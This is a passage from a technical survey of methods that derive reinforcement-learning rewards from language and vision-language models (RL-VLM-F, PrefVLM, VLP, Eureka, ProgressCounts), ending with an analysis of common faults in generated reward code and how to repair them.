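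4. A second prompt contains this analysis and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the analysis is unsure or finds no difference.
5. The program drops the pairs labelled −1 and trains the reward model on the rest.
6. The updated reward model recalculates the rewards of all stored experience, and the agent continues training.

The last step matters because the learning algorithm reuses old experience. If that experience kept its original rewards, the agent would learn partly from the outputs of earlier, worse reward models.

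Only the goal in the prompt changes between tasks. For the cloth task, it is "to fold the cloth diagonally from top left corner to bottom right corner". For most of the robot-arm tasks, the program requested labels for 40 pairs every 4,000 steps, up to 20,000 pairs. A run of two million steps that reaches this limit makes 40,000 calls, two per pair, while scoring every step would take two million calls. A person who took ten seconds per pair would need about 56 hours to label all 20,000.

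#### From a label to a reward

To learn from comparisons, the reward model needs a rule that connects the rewards of two images to the probability of a label. RL-VLM-F uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula from 1952. If the rewards of the two images are r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first image is better is

P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the first image's reward rises further above the second's. The loss for one pair is −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the VLM's choice. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss.

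Suppose the reward model gives the first image 1.2 and the second 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so P is 0.69. If the VLM preferred the first image, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. Training then raises the first reward and lowers the second, with a gradient proportional to 1 − P, or 0.31. If the VLM preferred the second image, its choice had a probability of only 0.31, so the loss is 1.17. Training then lowers the first reward and raises the second, with a gradient more than twice as large.

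Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the label equally well. Wang and colleagues prevent such drift by limiting the network's output to between −1 and 1, which also caps the probability for a pair at 0.88.

#### Seven tasks and five baselines

The seven tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, three robot-arm tasks (opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole), and three with deformable materials (folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling). The version of Gemini Pro available at the time labelled the images for every task except cloth folding. Each result is an average over five training runs.

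Wang and colleagues kept the policy's learning algorithm fixed and changed only the reward. Four baselines used pretrained models:

- **VLM Score** asks the same VLM for a score between 0 and 1 for each image and trains a reward model to reproduce it.
- **CLIP Score** is the cosine reward that Rocamonde and colleagues used.
- **BLIP-2 Score** computes the same kind of similarity with a different image-and-text model.
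- **RoboCLIP** compares a video of the whole episode with the task description. The researchers ran it only on the three robot-arm tasks.

RL-VLM-F did better than all four on every task where they were tested. CLIP and BLIP-2 solved only the pole task. The fifth baseline replaced the VLM's choices with perfect ones calculated from the benchmark's reward function. RL-VLM-F matched or exceeded it on six of the seven tasks and did worse on the cloth task.

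On the sweeping task, the VLM's labels trained a better agent than labels from the benchmark's own reward, which were supposed to be perfect. Wang and colleagues suspect that this reward is flawed because it includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which the robot doesn't need to do to sweep it into a hole. The VLM judged only how close the cube was to the hole.

The cloth task best justifies using images, so its weaker result is disappointing. Gemini Pro performed poorly on it, and the researchers switched to GPT-4V, whose usage limits allowed only 500 comparisons. It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the small number of labels and how much from the difficulty of judging a fold. RL-VLM-F still came closer to a diagonal fold than the other methods that use pretrained models.

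Some of the success depended on how the tasks were set up. For the robot-arm tasks, the researchers moved the camera, started the gripper close to the object and made the robot invisible in the images to focus the VLM on the object. The cloth task started with the robot already holding the corner. The policies also received the simulator's variables, including the positions of 64 points on the cloth, and only the reward model used images. The experiments show that a VLM can replace the reward function, but a robot without access to such variables would also need a policy that works from images.

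#### How accurate the labels have to be

Wang and colleagues sorted image pairs into ten groups by how much the true progress in the two images differed. As this difference shrank, the VLM made more mistakes and more often found no difference between the images. On every task, it gave more correct labels than incorrect ones.

The Bradley-Terry model explains why such labels can be good enough. Suppose the VLM picks the better of two images with probability q, and its errors are random. The loss is then smallest when P equals q, which happens when the rewards differ by

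r₁ − r₂ = ln(q / (1 − q))

For q = 0.8 the difference is 1.39, and for q = 0.55 it is 0.20. Random errors therefore shrink the gap between two rewards but leave them in the right order. Most errors also occur between nearly identical states, whose rewards should be close anyway. Systematic errors are far worse, because if the VLM consistently picks the worse of two kinds of image, q is below 0.5 and the reward model learns the reversed order.

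The learned rewards rose overall during a perfect demonstration, but with many small dips, and on the sweeping task they peaked before the end. The policies learned to solve the tasks despite these flaws.

Describing the images before choosing also helped. Success was lower on three of the four tasks tested when the prompt asked for the label right away. This may depend on the model, as with the judges that score text. *VLM-AR3L* (2026), which combines scores and comparisons from VLMs, tested several prompts on 100 image pairs per task. One small model, Phi-3.5, did best on Minecraft-style tasks when it answered directly with one of two options. Checking which prompt works best for a new model takes little work, since a hundred labelled pairs are enough.

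### Why comparing beat scoring

VLM Score used the same VLM as RL-VLM-F and made the same number of queries, but it did worse on every task. One cause is visible in the drawer task. Early in training, almost every image showed a closed drawer, so most of the scores were 0, and the reward model learned to always predict 0 because this gave a small error. Comparisons avoid this problem because the program draws the two images at random and either can be the better one, so the reward model can't achieve a small error by always giving the same answer.

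Another cause is that scores are only comparable if the VLM uses the same scale each time. Suppose two images show 50% and 60% progress, and the VLM scores them in separate calls. If it scores the first 10 points too high and the second 10 points too low, their order is reversed. When both images are in the same prompt, any tendency to score too high or too low applies to both and cancels out.

If this explanation is right, the benefit comes from seeing the images together and not from the format of the label. The GVL results support it, since Gemini's percentages were useless for single frames and well ordered when it saw the whole video. An experiment in *VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also supports it. On five robot-arm tasks, the experiment used scores from image models that score each image separately, either directly as rewards or to generate preference labels by comparing the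 total scores of two trajectories. The policies learned from recorded data, and the table shows their average success rates.

| Scoring model | Scores as rewards | Scores turned into preferences |
|---|---|---|
| R3M | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| VIP | 59.4% | 51.9% |
| LIV | 47.5% | 51.9% |
| CLIP | 51.7% | 53.6% |
| Rocamonde's method, no correction | 51.9% | 56.7% |
| Rocamonde's method, full correction | 47.3% | 42.2% |

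Preferences did better than direct rewards with four of the six scorers, but only R3M improved much. The other five averaged 51.6% success with direct rewards and 51.3% with preferences. Turning separate scores into comparisons adds no information about the images, and in this experiment it brought little benefit on average. The last two rows also suggest caution about the background correction, because at full strength it lowered success in both columns.

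One advantage of RL-VLM-F is that it received twice as many images as VLM Score, because both methods made the same number of queries and each comparison query contains two images. A test with an equal number of images would have been fairer to VLM Score, though it would not have changed the zeros in the drawer task.

#### Evidence from newer models

The VLMs in these experiments are long out of date, and a more capable model might score more consistently. *GenArena* (2026) tested this with several recent open models, including Qwen3-VL, as judges of generated images and videos. Comparing was consistently more accurate than scoring. With comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL beat a specialized 72-billion-parameter scorer at judging edited images. Comparing therefore still has an advantage with models newer than those of 2024, at least for judging pictures. However, nobody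 trained an agent on these judgements, and judging an edited photograph raises different problems from judging how far a robot arm has progressed toward opening a drawer.

Researchers still use direct scores. *RoboReward* (2026) evaluates models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as scorers of robot videos. It ranks GPT-5 mini above the full GPT-5, so a larger model is not always the better scorer.

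The VLM can also be shown more than two images at once. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces pairs with ranked lists and uses RL-VLM-F as a baseline. A complete ranking of five images implies ten pairwise comparisons. RL-VLM-F would need 20 calls for these, since it uses two prompts per comparison. But misjudging one image in a ranking can affect four of the ten comparisons.

### Ratings on a short scale

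In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue for going back to judging one trajectory at a time, with words instead of numbers. Their method, ERL-VLM, has Gemini rate a short stretch of behaviour on a scale such as "very bad", "bad", "ok", "good" and "very good". They object that each comparison carries little information, needs a prompt about twice as long, and may lead the VLM to invent a difference between two equally bad attempts. RL-VLM-F guards against invented differences by dropping unclear pairs, but only after querying the VLM about them.

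A rating can carry more information than a choice, up to 2.3 bits for five equally common ratings against 1 bit for two options. But early in training, nearly everything the agent does is bad, so the ratings are far from equally common. This problem ruined VLM Score's results on the drawer task, and Luu and colleagues also encountered it on a drawer task.

To train the reward model, they first add up its predicted rewards over the stretch of behaviour and rescale the sum to a number R between 0 and 1. Boundaries B₀ to Bₙ divide this range into one interval per rating. The probability of rating i is then proportional to

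exp(−(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

The product in the exponent is negative only when R lies between the two boundaries, so the rating whose interval contains R gets the highest probability. The boundaries are set so that the model predicts each rating as often as the VLM gives it. If a batch of training data contains only "bad" ratings, the boundaries can't be placed sensibly.

Luu and colleagues made every batch include examples of every rating and gave rare ratings more weight in the loss. Because VLM labels are sometimes wrong, they also replaced the usual loss, −ln P, with the mean absolute error, which is 2(1 − P) for a single rating. If the reward model gives a wrong label a probability P of 0.01, the usual loss is 4.6, and it grows without limit as P approaches 0. The mean absolute error is 1.98 and can never exceed 2, so a few bad labels cannot dominate training.

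With these changes, Luu and colleagues report that ERL-VLM clearly outperformed earlier ways of getting rewards from VLMs, in both robot control and household navigation. This weakens the case against scoring, because VLM Score failed partly due to how its reward model was trained, and better training can fix that without a better VLM. Ratings are a reasonable choice for long trajectories, where a second video would make the prompt much longer. The unstable scale is still a problem for single images that differ only slightly.

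### Spending human labels where the VLM is unsure

The methods so far use no human labels during training. PrefVLM, introduced in *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), uses human labels only for the pairs that are difficult for the machine to label. A program adds up similarity scores from LIV, a model similar to CLIP, over each of two 50-step stretches of behaviour and labels the stretch with the higher total as better.

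To find doubtful labels, PrefVLM checks each one against the current reward model. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a definite label is simply −ln P, the loss from the Bradley-Terry example. A label that the reward model considers likely has a low value (0.37 in that example), and a surprising one has a high value (1.17). Two thresholds then decide what happens:

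- Below the lower threshold, the program accepts LIV's label.
- Above the upper threshold, it assumes the label is wrong and reverses it.
- In between, it sends a random selection of pairs to a person, as far as the labelling budget allows.

The lower threshold is lenient at the start, when the reward model is still poor, and becomes stricter over time. The human labels also improve LIV itself by training small added layers, while its main network stays fixed. The same layers learn to predict which action the agent took between two consecutive images, which needs no human labels and teaches them how the scene changes. Without this extra training, the agent's success rate rose at first and then fell, because the labels described the clumsy behaviour of early training and the agent no longer behaved that way.

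Ghosh and colleagues tested PrefVLM on five tasks involving doors, drawers and windows, with five runs per task. PrefVLM needed 1,000 trusted labels to match PEBBLE with 2,000. PEBBLE is a standard method that learns from preference labels alone. At ten seconds per label, that saves a person almost three hours per task. After LIV had adapted to one task, such as closing a door, a related task, such as closing a drawer, needed only 500 labels. The 500 does not include the labels for the first task, so the saving grows with the number of related tasks.

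Choosing uncertain pairs accounts for only part of the saving. A version that asked people to label random pairs also beat PEBBLE with the same number of labels, though it did worse than the full method. Without any human labels, LIV's labels failed to train a useful policy, even with the filter on. This is because the filter accepts labels that match the reward model's predictions, and training the reward model on bad labels makes it match more of them.

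A policy trained with RL-VLM-F opened a drawer in the same benchmark without any human labels, which seems to contradict this result. The difference is probably due to the VLM. LIV scores each image separately, while Gemini Pro was given both images and described them before choosing. The camera and robot in RL-VLM-F were also arranged to make the task easier. Ghosh and colleagues' result shows that a few human labels can make up for a weak scorer. With a strong scorer, the same sorting procedure would presumably send fewer pairs to people, but the saving might also be smaller because there is less to correct.

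### A model trained only to compare

Liu and colleagues also trained a dedicated preference model called VLP. It takes a video and an instruction and outputs a score, and the video with the higher score is preferred. Like CLIP, it scores one video at a time, but it learned to score from comparisons between robot videos.

The training data came from 45 robot-arm tasks and needed no human preference labels. For each task, a hand-written control program produced good episodes. Stopping the program halfway through the stages of the task gave mediocre episodes, and random actions gave bad ones. The order of quality was therefore known in advance. VLP learned three kinds of comparison from these videos:

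- For two videos of the same task, the better episode wins.
- If the instruction belongs to a different task, the two videos count as equal.
- For videos of two different tasks, the one that matches the instruction wins, even if it shows random movements and the other shows an expert.

On five tasks outside the training data, VLP's labels matched those calculated from the benchmark's reward function 97.4% of the time. Policies trained on 100 VLP labels per task reached an average success rate of 71.0%, compared with 62.9% for the calculated labels and at most 60.4% for the scorers in the table above. With two other learning algorithms, VLP's labels also did better than the calculated ones, by 2 and 6 percentage points.

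It is odd that the model's labels led to better results than the labels used to measure its accuracy. On two of the tasks, all the labels agreed and the results were identical, so the advantage comes entirely from the other three. For pressing a button, 7% of the labels differed, and success rose from 72.6% to 90.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's reward describes the goal poorly, as Wang and colleagues did for the sweeping task. That is plausible, but with only 100 labels per task, a few changes that happened to help could have a similar effect.

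VLP saves a modest number of labels here. A person could give 100 labels in about 17 minutes, so the method is worthwhile only for someone with many tasks. VLP also requires other human work, since somebody had to write control programs for 45 tasks and divide each task into stages. The five test tasks use the same robot and simulator as the training tasks, which makes them a much easier test than a new robot in a new room.

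Liu and colleagues also tested instructions that named the wrong colour for the object, and accuracy stayed at 97.0%, the same as with the right colour. They interpret this as strong generalization, but it could equally mean that VLP does not use the colour in the instruction. That does no harm when there is only one drawer in the picture. If a robot had to open the red drawer and leave the green one shut, such a preference model could reward it for opening either.

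## What the pretrained model supplies and what people still supply

An untrained network has to learn from labels what "stubborn" or "folded" means. A pretrained model's training data already included such words, which is the main reason it can replace labels. But designing a reward also requires knowing which quantities matter to the task and how designers usually turn them into reward terms. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another.

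### What a concept means

Kwon and colleagues tested knowledge of concepts with four classic two-player games, including Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player has two actions, so a game has four possible outcomes. The prompt listed the outcomes with their payoffs, left out the name of the game, and asked GPT-3 which outcomes met an objective. It contained no examples. The four objectives were:

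- **total welfare:** the players' payoffs have the largest possible sum;
- **equality:** both players get the same;
- **Rawlsian fairness:** the player who gets less gets as much as possible;
- **Pareto-optimality:** no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off.

In this version of Chicken, the payoffs are (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (0, 0). The first three outcomes have the highest total welfare and are Pareto-optimal. The first and last give both players the same payoff. Only the first is Rawlsian, meaning that it maximizes the lower of the two payoffs.

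For comparison, a second prompt asked which options the players should select but didn't name an objective. Labelling accuracy was 0.61 with the objective and 0.19 without it. Random guessing would score between 0.08 and 0.17, depending on the objective. Agents trained on the two sets of labels scored 0.88 and 0.54 respectively. The agents scored higher than the labels because an agent has to find only one correct outcome, while the labels should cover all of them.

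The prompt also made GPT-3 define each objective before answering. The model defined three correctly but got Rawlsian fairness wrong, describing instead the minimum a player could get when the other player maximizes their own reward. Its definition of Pareto-optimality was correct, but it still applied the concept incorrectly in some labels.

Some of GPT-3's accuracy may come from having seen these games before. Kwon and colleagues scrambled the payoffs, so that in Chicken the pair (2, 2) belonged to a different combination of actions. This doesn't change which payoffs satisfy each objective, so a model that works through the numbers should do equally well. But accuracy fell for most objectives, and the benefit of naming the objective shrank by a quarter, from 48 percentage points to 36. They suspect that GPT-3 had learned the usual payoffs from its training data. Scrambling also changes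 the order of the options, which can itself affect a model's answers, so the drop may not be due to recall alone.

### How many labels this saves

Kwon and colleagues also estimated how many labels the prompt replaced in the negotiation game DealOrNoDeal. They gave the small network increasing numbers of labelled negotiations, half good and half bad. It needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3, which was given three. If reading and judging a negotiation takes a minute, labelling 300 takes five hours for each negotiating style.

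The saving was much smaller in the Ultimatum Game, where ten labels were enough for the small network, so one example with an explanation saved only about nine. The saving also depends on the language model. GPT-2's labels for the negotiations were 24% more accurate than the small network's, but the agents trained on them were 2.7% less accurate, so using GPT-2 brought no useful saving.

The figure of "hundreds" is also relative to a network that could not use the explanations in the prompt, so part of the saving comes from being able to state the rule in words. A designer who could write the rule as code would not need the labels either.

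### Which quantities matter

Eureka, which searches for reward code by training on it, can start from a human-written reward instead of its own first drafts. Ma and colleagues selected several of the two-hand tasks to test this. On all of them, the resulting reward did better than both the human reward and the one from Eureka's ordinary search, even where the human reward was poor.

One of these tasks is pouring from a kettle into a bucket. The human reward uses the distances from one hand's fingertips to the kettle's handle, from the other hand's fingertips to the bucket's handle, and from the kettle's spout to the bucket. These quantities are sensible, but the term for the spout switches on only when the five fingertip distances of each hand add up to less than 0.7. In the training run that went into the prompt, the total for the hand at the bucket averaged 0.88, so most of the time the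 robot probably got no reward for moving the spout closer to the bucket. Policies trained on the human reward succeeded 11% of the time. After GPT-4 revised the reward once, the success rate was 91%.

Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which variables are relevant but are less skilled at building rewards from them. The kettle experiment fits this well but doesn't prove it, because the human reward gave GPT-4 a program structure as well as a choice of variables. A cleaner test would put only the list of variables in the prompt. If a person's choice of variables does improve the search, then GPT-4 was not choosing them as well by itself.

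ProgressCounts asks a language model only for measures of progress. Its results show that the model can pick useful quantities, but people write the helper functions for measuring them. Sarukkai and colleagues acknowledge that this library of functions indirectly suggests which calculations are useful.

### How reward terms are usually written

The overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) notes that reward code for simulated robots is available on the internet, so it is reasonable to expect language models to produce variations on it. A model trained on many such programs can reproduce their usual parts, such as a distance term, a success bonus and a penalty on large actions.

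Some of this knowledge comes from the prompt, however. Eureka's prompt recommends keeping rewards in a fixed range with functions such as the exponential, and requires a separate, named scaling constant for each transformed term. Many of the published Eureka rewards have this form. The tips apply to any task, so the claim that Eureka uses no task-specific prompting is correct, but they are still advice from experienced designers. The system prompt of *MLREF* (2026), a method for reusing parts of reward programs, repeats Eureka's almost word for word.

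The tips in Eureka's prompt aren't enough on their own. Eureka did worse with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, and since the task descriptions and the simulator were the same, the difference comes from the model. It could be due to weaker coding, less knowledge of robotics or poorer use of feedback, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

### Recalled rewards and new ones

If GPT-4 had only reproduced the benchmark's original rewards from memory, it would be of little use on a new task. Comparing the text of the programs would not show whether it had, because different code can do the same thing. In an example from *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), a model reconstructed a puzzle from its training data when given the function name `Tickets` and an input called `peopleInLine`. The program must work out whether every customer can get change when tickets cost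 $25 and customers pay with $25, $50 or $100 bills. The model's code looked almost nothing like the original but gave the same answer on all 11 test inputs, while a reference model's code matched on only one.

Ma and colleagues compared the generated rewards with the human-written ones by calculating both for every state transition in a training run and measuring their correlation. On the Isaac Gym tasks, most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones but still trained better policies. A few correlations were negative, including −0.30 for a cabinet-opening reward that did far better than the human one.

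This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not copy the benchmark's own rewards, but weaker evidence that its rewards are original, because rescaling alone can lower a correlation. For example, the cabinet reward contains the term e^(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open. For five evenly spaced values of x from 0 to 0.4, this term has a correlation of 0.78 with x, although both rank the five states in the same order.

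Rescaling one quantity this way cannot make the correlation negative, so the negative cases involve real differences. Ma and colleagues regard them as new design principles that may run counter to human intuition, but the code for one of them, a reward for turning an object in a robot hand (correlation −0.26), looks more like a lucky mistake. The simulator describes an orientation by four numbers, and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. Multiplying the object's numbers by the target's and adding up the products gives 1 or −1 for a perfect match, and 0 when the object is half a turn away. The rotation term in the generated code is 1 when this sum is 1, 0.78 at 0.5, 1 at 0, and 1.65 at −1, so the worst orientation gets the same value as one of the two perfect matches. The policy probably succeeded because the highest value happens to fall on the other perfect match.

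The correlations were also lower on harder tasks. Ma and colleagues infer that human rewards for hard tasks are further from the best possible, which leaves more room for different and better ones. But they note that the harder tasks are less common in the research literature. The correlations would show the same trend if GPT-4 had partly recalled rewards for the familiar tasks.

#### The argument from the training cut-off

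Ma and colleagues' other argument is that both benchmarks are too recent for GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, to have seen much about them. This works against exact copying of the benchmark code, but it has several limits:

- Many of the Isaac Gym tasks are older than the benchmark. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had used them widely, so GPT-4 could have seen rewards for the same tasks in other simulators.
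- A new task can consist of familiar parts. Pouring from a kettle was new as a benchmark task, but reaching for a handle and gripping it were not.
- The argument applies only to models with that cut-off. Sarukkai and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 on the same two-hand tasks, by which time the benchmark, its rewards and the Eureka paper were all public.

Even pen spinning, which Ma and colleagues call a truly novel task, is a limited test of this kind. The reward was for turning the pen to a target orientation, and the benchmark already included the same task with a cube.

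#### Tests with names removed

Researchers can test for recall more directly by replacing meaningful names with uninformative ones, which should worsen performance if the model relies on recognizing the task. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) ran this test on world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions. Its method, Pinductor, performed worse across the environments with uninformative names. A competing method lost less and in some cases improved, perhaps because suggestive names can also mislead. Each setting had only ten runs, so part of the difference may be noise.

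Even after the renaming, the model's output mentioned MiniGrid, the benchmark behind the tasks, in 48 of 50 Pinductor runs. These mentions don't prove that the model used knowledge of MiniGrid, but they show that a well-known benchmark is hard to disguise.

*When Names Disappear* (2025) found a similar effect in ordinary code. Models predicted a program's output less accurately when its variables and functions lost their meaningful names, even though the program did the same thing. When the researchers kept the names but changed the inputs, models occasionally gave the published dataset's answers for the original inputs. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026), models searching for the lowest point of a mathematical function sometimes recognized it as a standard test function and then improved quickly. Recognizing the function helped less when the researchers transformed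 its inputs and outputs.

None of these three experiments involves reward code, but they make it likely that a reward-writing model also depends on variable names such as `fingertip_pos`. Designers can easily address this by giving variables clear names. How well Eureka would perform with uninformative names is an open question.

#### Unfamiliar physics

A language model can recognize progress without being able to predict what an action will do. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, tested such predictions with two kinds of multiple-choice questions. The model did relatively poorly both at picking the true next observation over a random one, given an observation and an action, and at picking the action that led from one observation to the next.

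The language model's preferences were much more useful. In a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, a reward model trained on the language model's comparisons gave high rewards for picking up the key and opening the door. An agent trained on these rewards learned much faster than one rewarded only at the goal. But keys and doors in the grid world work as they do in everyday life, so common knowledge was enough to make the comparisons.

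When an environment has rules unfamiliar to the pretrained model, people or data have to supply them. Klissarov and colleagues report that training the model further on examples from the environment significantly improved its rewards under unfamiliar dynamics. *From Laws to Motivation* (2024) instead adds a summary of the agent's earlier experience to the prompt before the model writes reward code, without changing the model's weights.

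### What people still supply

The table lists the human input for six methods. It leaves out the learning algorithm and the simulator itself, which all of them need.

| Method | Text | Labels or examples | Code | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted scorer (Kwon and colleagues) | Rules, objective, question | One to ten judged episodes; none for familiar concepts | Programs that turn episodes into text and answers into numbers | Tuning the prompt |
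| Text2Reward | Instruction | None, or a library of verified reward programs | Outline of the environment as Python classes | Optional comments on the trained agent |
| Eureka (Ma and colleagues) | Task description | None | Simulator code listing the variables; fitness function | General tips on reward design |
| ProgressCounts (Sarukkai and colleagues) | One-sentence description | None | List of variables; helper functions; success reward | Setting the size of the exploration bonus |
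| CLIP similarity | One-sentence description | None | None for the reward | Realistic textures, camera angle |
| RL-VLM-F (Wang and colleagues) | Goal description | None | None for the reward | Camera view, starting position, invisible robot, choice of VLM |

Some of what people supply takes little work. Sarukkai and colleagues estimate that a practitioner can write the helper functions in minutes, and one library serves a family of tasks. The matrix games needed more human work than is obvious at first. GPT-3's answers varied so much in form that the researchers read them by hand instead of using a program. They also tuned the prompt's wording on Battle of the Sexes, one of the four games in the results, so the accuracy of 0.61 may be slightly too high for a new game.

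The entries in the text column can contain a good deal of design. For the task of sweeping a cube into a hole, RL-VLM-F was given the goal "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", which already names the quantity to reward. The benchmark descriptions in Eureka's prompts sometimes contain a strategy. The one for passing an object between two hands states that the hand can't touch the target or roll the object across, so it has to throw the object. A user who typed only "pass the object to the other hand" would give GPT-4 less help.

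A simulator has a setting that makes the robot invisible, but a real camera will show the arm. Wang and colleagues suggest inpainting, in which software replaces the robot in each image with a plausible background. This adds a step that can fail, and it would remove information needed to judge tasks where the robot's grip or posture matters.

### Choosing a route

The choice of method depends mostly on where success is easiest to recognize. In a drawer task, the simulator reports success as a single number, so reward code is the obvious choice. A search like Eureka's can try hundreds of programs when training is fast and takes little compute, but ProgressCounts is more attractive when each run is slow or takes a lot of compute, because it needed only four candidates per task.

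Comparing images is the better choice for tasks such as folding cloth, where a single image or a short sequence shows how well the agent is doing. One frame may not show speed or force. CLIP similarity takes less compute and is worth trying for a distinctive pose, but it failed on most of the tasks where Wang and colleagues compared it with RL-VLM-F.

Training an agent to negotiate politely calls for a prompted language model as the scorer, because each negotiation is already close to text and a user can judge a few examples more easily than define politeness. This kind of scorer works better for agents that already have the basic skill than for those that must learn a long task from scratch.

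Klissarov and colleagues compared the main ways to get rewards from a model on web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and robot-arm control. They used Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma, a small VLM, for images. Only preferences produced useful rewards in all four settings. Direct scores did nearly as well on the short web tasks but fell far behind in NetHack, which is long and open-ended. Similarity scores did worst overall. How well reward code worked depended heavily on whether the environment offered suitable variables, and given enough knowledge of how the environment works, code could match preferences.

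Preferences are therefore a sensible default when the designer knows little about the environment's internals. The ranking may not hold for stronger models, and it is weak evidence about Eureka, which used GPT-4 and up to 400 candidates per task. If a simulator has the right variables and a reliable success test, code is still the better first choice, because it takes almost no compute to run and a person can read it.

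### How accurate "no human labels" is

Kwon and colleagues' method uses human labels whenever the prompt contains judged examples, but it needs very few. The negotiation experiments used three per objective. The matrix games needed none, since a phrase such as "total welfare" was enough to describe the objective.

In the standard version of Eureka, no person judges episodes during the search, but a person supplies that judgement beforehand by writing the few lines of code for the fitness function that scores every trained policy. ProgressCounts also relies on a human-written success test, which it uses both to evaluate policies and to give rewards during training. The version of Eureka for a running humanoid had no suitable fitness function, so it relied on a person's comments after each training run. Text2Reward can produce a first reward without labels or a fitness function, but the user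 then has to watch the agent to find out whether the reward worked.

RL-VLM-F has the strongest claim to replacing human input, because its reward model learns entirely from the VLM's choices and the method needs no success test in code. CLIP similarity doesn't need one either. People still supplied judgement outside the training itself. Rocamonde's group watched episodes to find out which poses the humanoid had learned. Wang and colleagues could measure how poorly Gemini Pro did on the cloth task because the benchmark had its own reward. A user with a new task has no such measure, and would have to look at some of the results to discover that the VLM was judging them badly.

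## How generated reward code is gamed and repaired

A person can read a reward program line by line, so its faults are easier to trace than those of a VLM's judgement. The same faults also tend to recur. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 49 generated reward functions that had done badly in a short training run and been sent back to the language model for revision. (This is a different group from the one behind RL-VLM-F.) They found that 23 of the functions gave a bonus at every step, 17 were based on a misreading of a variable or an action, and one had terms too weak to guide the agent. The other eight were mixed or unclear.

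The researchers assigned these labels themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently labelled the same 49 functions, and its labels matched theirs on 35. It identified all 17 misreadings but put eight of the 23 per-step bonuses in other categories. The counts are a fair guide to which faults are common, but the categories are not sharply separated.

### Bonuses paid at every step

Suppose an agent has to carry a key to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. To encourage the agent to keep the key, the reward program adds 0.02 for every step on which it holds the key. The discount factor is 0.99, and the agent has the key from the start. The returns are

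finish on step 50: 0.02 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99) + 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.79 + 0.61 = 1.40

never finish: 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.00

Finishing quickly is even worse, since an agent that reaches the goal on step 10 gets only about 1.10. At this discount factor, collecting the small bonus at every step forever is worth 100 times as much as collecting it once. Delaying the goal by one step loses the agent about 1% of the goal's value but adds another 0.02 in bonus. Waiting gives a higher return whenever the bonus is above roughly 0.0101. The problem remains under a time limit, because the best policy is then to hold the key until the last possible step before finishing.

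The usual repair is to give the bonus only once. With a single bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key, an agent that finishes on step 50 gets a return of about 0.81, while one that picks up the key but never finishes gets 0.2. This is close to potential-based shaping with a potential that rises by 0.2 when the agent first gets the key.

The program has to keep track of whether it has already given a reward. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, each reward function has a small store of values that lasts for one episode, where it can record "key picked up". Without this record, an agent could repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again, collecting the reward every second step for a return of about 10.

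The main test environment was MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes. This fault appears in the training record as a high average reward with a low success rate. The prompt for the grid tasks already asked for one-time bonuses, so an instruction alone does not reliably prevent the fault.

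### Misread variables

In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward. A language model may mistake these numbers for compass directions and write code that rewards turning on the spot instead of moving. In other cases, the code uses a variable that the environment doesn't supply.

Reward code that refers to an invented variable often runs without crashing, because the published programs look up most variables by name with a Python function that returns a default value if the name doesn't exist. The bonus that depends on the variable is then never awarded, and a test run on dummy inputs doesn't reveal the error. The error may show in the training record as a reward component that stays at exactly zero, as the whole reward did in the Freeway program. Calling the reward function on a few made-up steps with known correct rewards would catch many of these errors before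 training.

The repair is to tell the model what the variables and action numbers mean, but more information isn't always better. In a study by Wang and colleagues, MiniGrid tasks came with short sentences about what had just happened, such as the agent picking up a key. When they removed these sentences, success rose from 55.2% to 86.8% on the KeyCorridor task but fell by 2.2 percentage points on DoorKey-8×8. The researchers suspect that sentences about irrelevant objects in KeyCorridor led the model to write overly specific rewards. The evidence is weak, because each condition had only five runs and results varied widely between runs.

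### Terms too weak to guide the agent

A reward term can be correct but have no effect on what the agent learns. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to plug a charger into a socket. One generated reward contained the term e^(−200d), where d is the distance to the socket in metres. At 5 cm this is 0.00005, so moving the charger closer earned almost nothing. The robot instead turned the charger to the right angle in mid-air, because the reward for the angle did not depend on the distance.

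The rewritten code changed 200 to 20, which raised the term at 5 cm to 0.37. It also multiplied the angle reward by a measure of closeness, so the robot earned most of it near the socket.

A reward can also provide too little incentive near the goal. In another trajectory, the arm held the charger in front of the socket until time ran out, because the distance reward had levelled off and hovering still earned reward at every step. The repair added a term, e^(−d/0.01), which rises steeply in the last centimetre. Moving from 1 cm to the 5 mm that counts as success increases this term by 0.24 (before weights), compared with 0.09 for e^(−20d).

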